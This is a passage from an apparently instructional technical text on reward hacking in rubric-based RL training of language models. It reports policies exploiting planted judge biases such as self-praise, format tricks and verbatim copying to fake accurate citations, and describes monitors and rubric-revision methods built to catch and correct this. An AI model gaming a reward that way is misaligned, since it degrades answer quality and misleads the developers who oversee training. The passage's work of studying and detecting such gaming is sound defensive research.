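| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

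The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in the good ones. Hacking began later when the ratio was low, probably because training on the rubric then did little to encourage the feature, or even discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. How rare a feature is at the start may also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench because these features were rare.

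Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which was also the hardest feature to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A developer who checks only every few hundred steps could miss the whole change.

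Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. General benchmarks don't always show such damage. When the policy learned self-praise on VerInstruct, its score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

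Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the start of the hacking from training logs. The agent gets the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean reward or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often the exploit appears and narrows down the step where it became much more frequent. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the start ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model it ran on. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

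These results probably overstate the agent's ability, since each run had one planted bias and real judges have many overlapping ones. The policy hacked the reward in all six runs, so the comparison can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also had late responses to compare with early ones, so it is unclear how soon it would raise an alarm during training.

### Adding criteria from comparisons

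Once monitoring reveals a fault, the developer can stop training and edit the rubric by hand. Several methods instead have a model revise the rubric while the policy trains. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe one called OnlineRubrics, which repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight responses to a prompt. The earlier version is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
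2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria, and a second pass merges duplicates. About eight new criteria remain.
4. The judge scores the responses with the original rubric plus the new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.

The argument for adding criteria is mathematical. Suppose the ideal reward is a weighted sum of every criterion that matters, and the rubric contains only some of them, with the right weights. Let $g_{\text{ideal}}$ be the update that the ideal reward would give and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the actual rubric. Then

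$$\lVert g_{\text{ideal}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le G \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $G$ depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit on the error. The formula doesn't cover what happens if the method adds a criterion that shouldn't be there.

Answer D to the bicarbonate question meets all seven criteria despite its padding and its false claim about potassium. A model comparing it with answer B might add "Stays on the question of dosing" and "Makes no false claim about potassium", each with a weight of 1.0. D's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.73 (5.3/7.3), and B's would rise from 0.49 to 0.63 (4.6/7.3). D would still lead because B fails the dosing criterion even though its dose is safe. Also rewording that criterion to accept B's dose would put B ahead, 0.77 to 0.73,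 but OnlineRubrics only adds criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on about 1,860 expert ones, all with human-written rubrics. The last column shows the version that compares the policy with its previous step:

| Test | Human rubrics, fixed | Plus criteria drawn from single responses | Plus criteria from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
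| Held-out everyday prompts | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| Held-out expert prompts | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

The largest gain is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, where a model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. It shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. On the held-out prompts, the gain over fixed rubrics is a little over two points, and criteria drawn from single responses account for most of it. Comparing responses seems to matter more on Arena-Hard, where drawing criteria from single responses did slightly worse than keeping the rubric fixed.

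### Keeping the criteria that separate responses

Shao and colleagues used evolving rubrics to train their research agent, DR Tulu. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads web search results for each question and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's responses, including what the policy found online. It then writes new positive criteria to reward useful information that the rubric didn't yet cover, and new negative criteria to penalise faults that have appeared, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

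The list would soon become too long, so a program prunes the added criteria. It deletes any criterion on which all the responses got the same score, and of the rest it keeps only those whose scores have the highest standard deviations.

This raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with using only the first set of criteria, and the lead grew across 2,500 training steps. Giving the rubric writer search results before training helped by a similar amount. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average on four benchmarks was 56.7 with search results and 55.6 without them.

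The ranking favours criteria that about half the responses meet. In a group of 16 responses, a criterion that 8 meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a criterion that 15 meet has a standard deviation of only 0.24. If half the responses share a harmless habit, such as opening with a summary, and only one recommends a lethal dose, a criterion about the habit would outrank one about safe doses. Safety criteria therefore belong in the permanent set, where the program can't delete them.

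### Remembering earlier revisions

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu revise the rubric using only the current responses, so they may repeat an edit that failed a hundred steps earlier. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a record of past problems and edits. GPT-OSS-120B diagnoses each response, noting signs of reward hacking and possible flaws in the rubric. GPT-5.1 summarises the diagnoses for the current step, reads the summaries of the last four steps, and searches the record for similar problems and the results of earlier edits. It then corrects a fault, raises the standard on something the policy has mastered, or leaves the rubric alone. Unlike OnlineRubrics, it can reword, reweight, split, merge or delete existing criteria.

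On its best settings, AMARIS beat RaR's fixed rubrics by 4.0 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.8 on HealthBench. A more controlled test used one general rubric for all prompts and changed only how the rubric developed:

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final version, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
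| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Revising the rubric with memory improved results by 1.8 to 3.2 points over the first version, while revising it without memory gained almost nothing. But a new policy trained on the final rubric from the start did nearly as well as the one trained with memory-based revision. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a better rubric rather than from changing it as the policy improves.

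*MetaRubric* reports the opposite result. A policy trained with its method scored 13.02 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard when the rubric changed during training. A new policy trained on the final rubric scored only 9.04, hardly more than the untrained model's 8.83. Using the original criteria and weights throughout, with the rest of the method unchanged, gave 9.85, so the final rubric seems to have been no better than the original when kept fixed. Its weights reflect the errors a policy makes late in training, so they may not suit a policy that is just starting. The general rubric in the AMARIS test may depend less on the stage of training. Since the two results conflict, a developer should test a revised rubric on a new policy before reusing it.

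### What revision costs

**Rewards stop being comparable.** D's score fell from 1.0 to 0.73 in the example above although the answer hadn't changed. GRPO's comparison of responses to one prompt still works, as long as the same rubric scores them all. But training reward can't be compared across revisions, because a fall may only mean that the rubric has become stricter. The developer therefore needs a fixed set of test prompts and rubrics for scoring every checkpoint, as Rezaei and colleagues had.

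**New criteria may be redundant or arbitrary.** A model asked to find differences between two responses will usually find some, whether or not they matter. *MetaRubric* has the best safeguard, although it only rewords existing criteria. It accepts a revision only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review confirms that the meaning is the same. Even with this filter, it revised 45% of its HealthBench criteria. The panel used to approve revisions also influences the reward, so a different panel should monitor training.

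**The reviser may miss the same errors as the judge.** In AMARIS, GPT-OSS-120B both scores the responses and diagnoses what is wrong with them. If it overlooks the missing lower dose in answer A when it grades the step-by-step criterion, it may overlook it again in the diagnosis. Rezaei and colleagues used two OpenAI models, one to propose criteria and one to grade. Revision can still help when one model does both jobs. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both, 1,000 steps of training raised the average benchmark score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But a reviser from a different company is more likely to catch what the judge misses.

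**Revision takes computing power.** AMARIS processes about 2.7 million tokens per step, or just over a billion in a run of 400 steps. Revising the rubric in the background adds about 5% to the training time, compared with 92% if training waits for each revision. The scores were almost the same either way, but running revisions in the background doesn't reduce the cost of the model calls.

Papers differ on how often to revise the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric can be so strict early on that every response scores low, and that revising once per pass through the data is too slow. It updates the rubric writer within every training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) waits until responses have received nearly the same reward for some time. Evidence from AMARIS suggests that the exact interval matters little. Varying it among one, two, four,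 six and eight steps changed the scores on six of seven benchmarks by at most 0.7 points.

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that all these methods react to what the policy has already done. It instead simulates reward hacking and repairs the rubric before training. This can catch predictable faults, but monitoring is still necessary for the others.

### Choosing what to change

- **Stop** if neither the panel's reward nor the self-internalization gap has improved for about 100 steps, and go back to the best checkpoint.
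- **Change the judge** if the panel rejects many of its new credits across several kinds of criteria.
- **Reword a criterion** if the judge and the panel disagree mainly about that one, or if experts approve of answers that fail it. Then repeat the flip test on the new wording.
- **Add a criterion** if the judge and the panel agree, but judges who don't see the rubric prefer an earlier checkpoint and the newer responses share a specific fault. If the only fault is general padding, a reward for precision such as FORK is likely to work better than another criterion.
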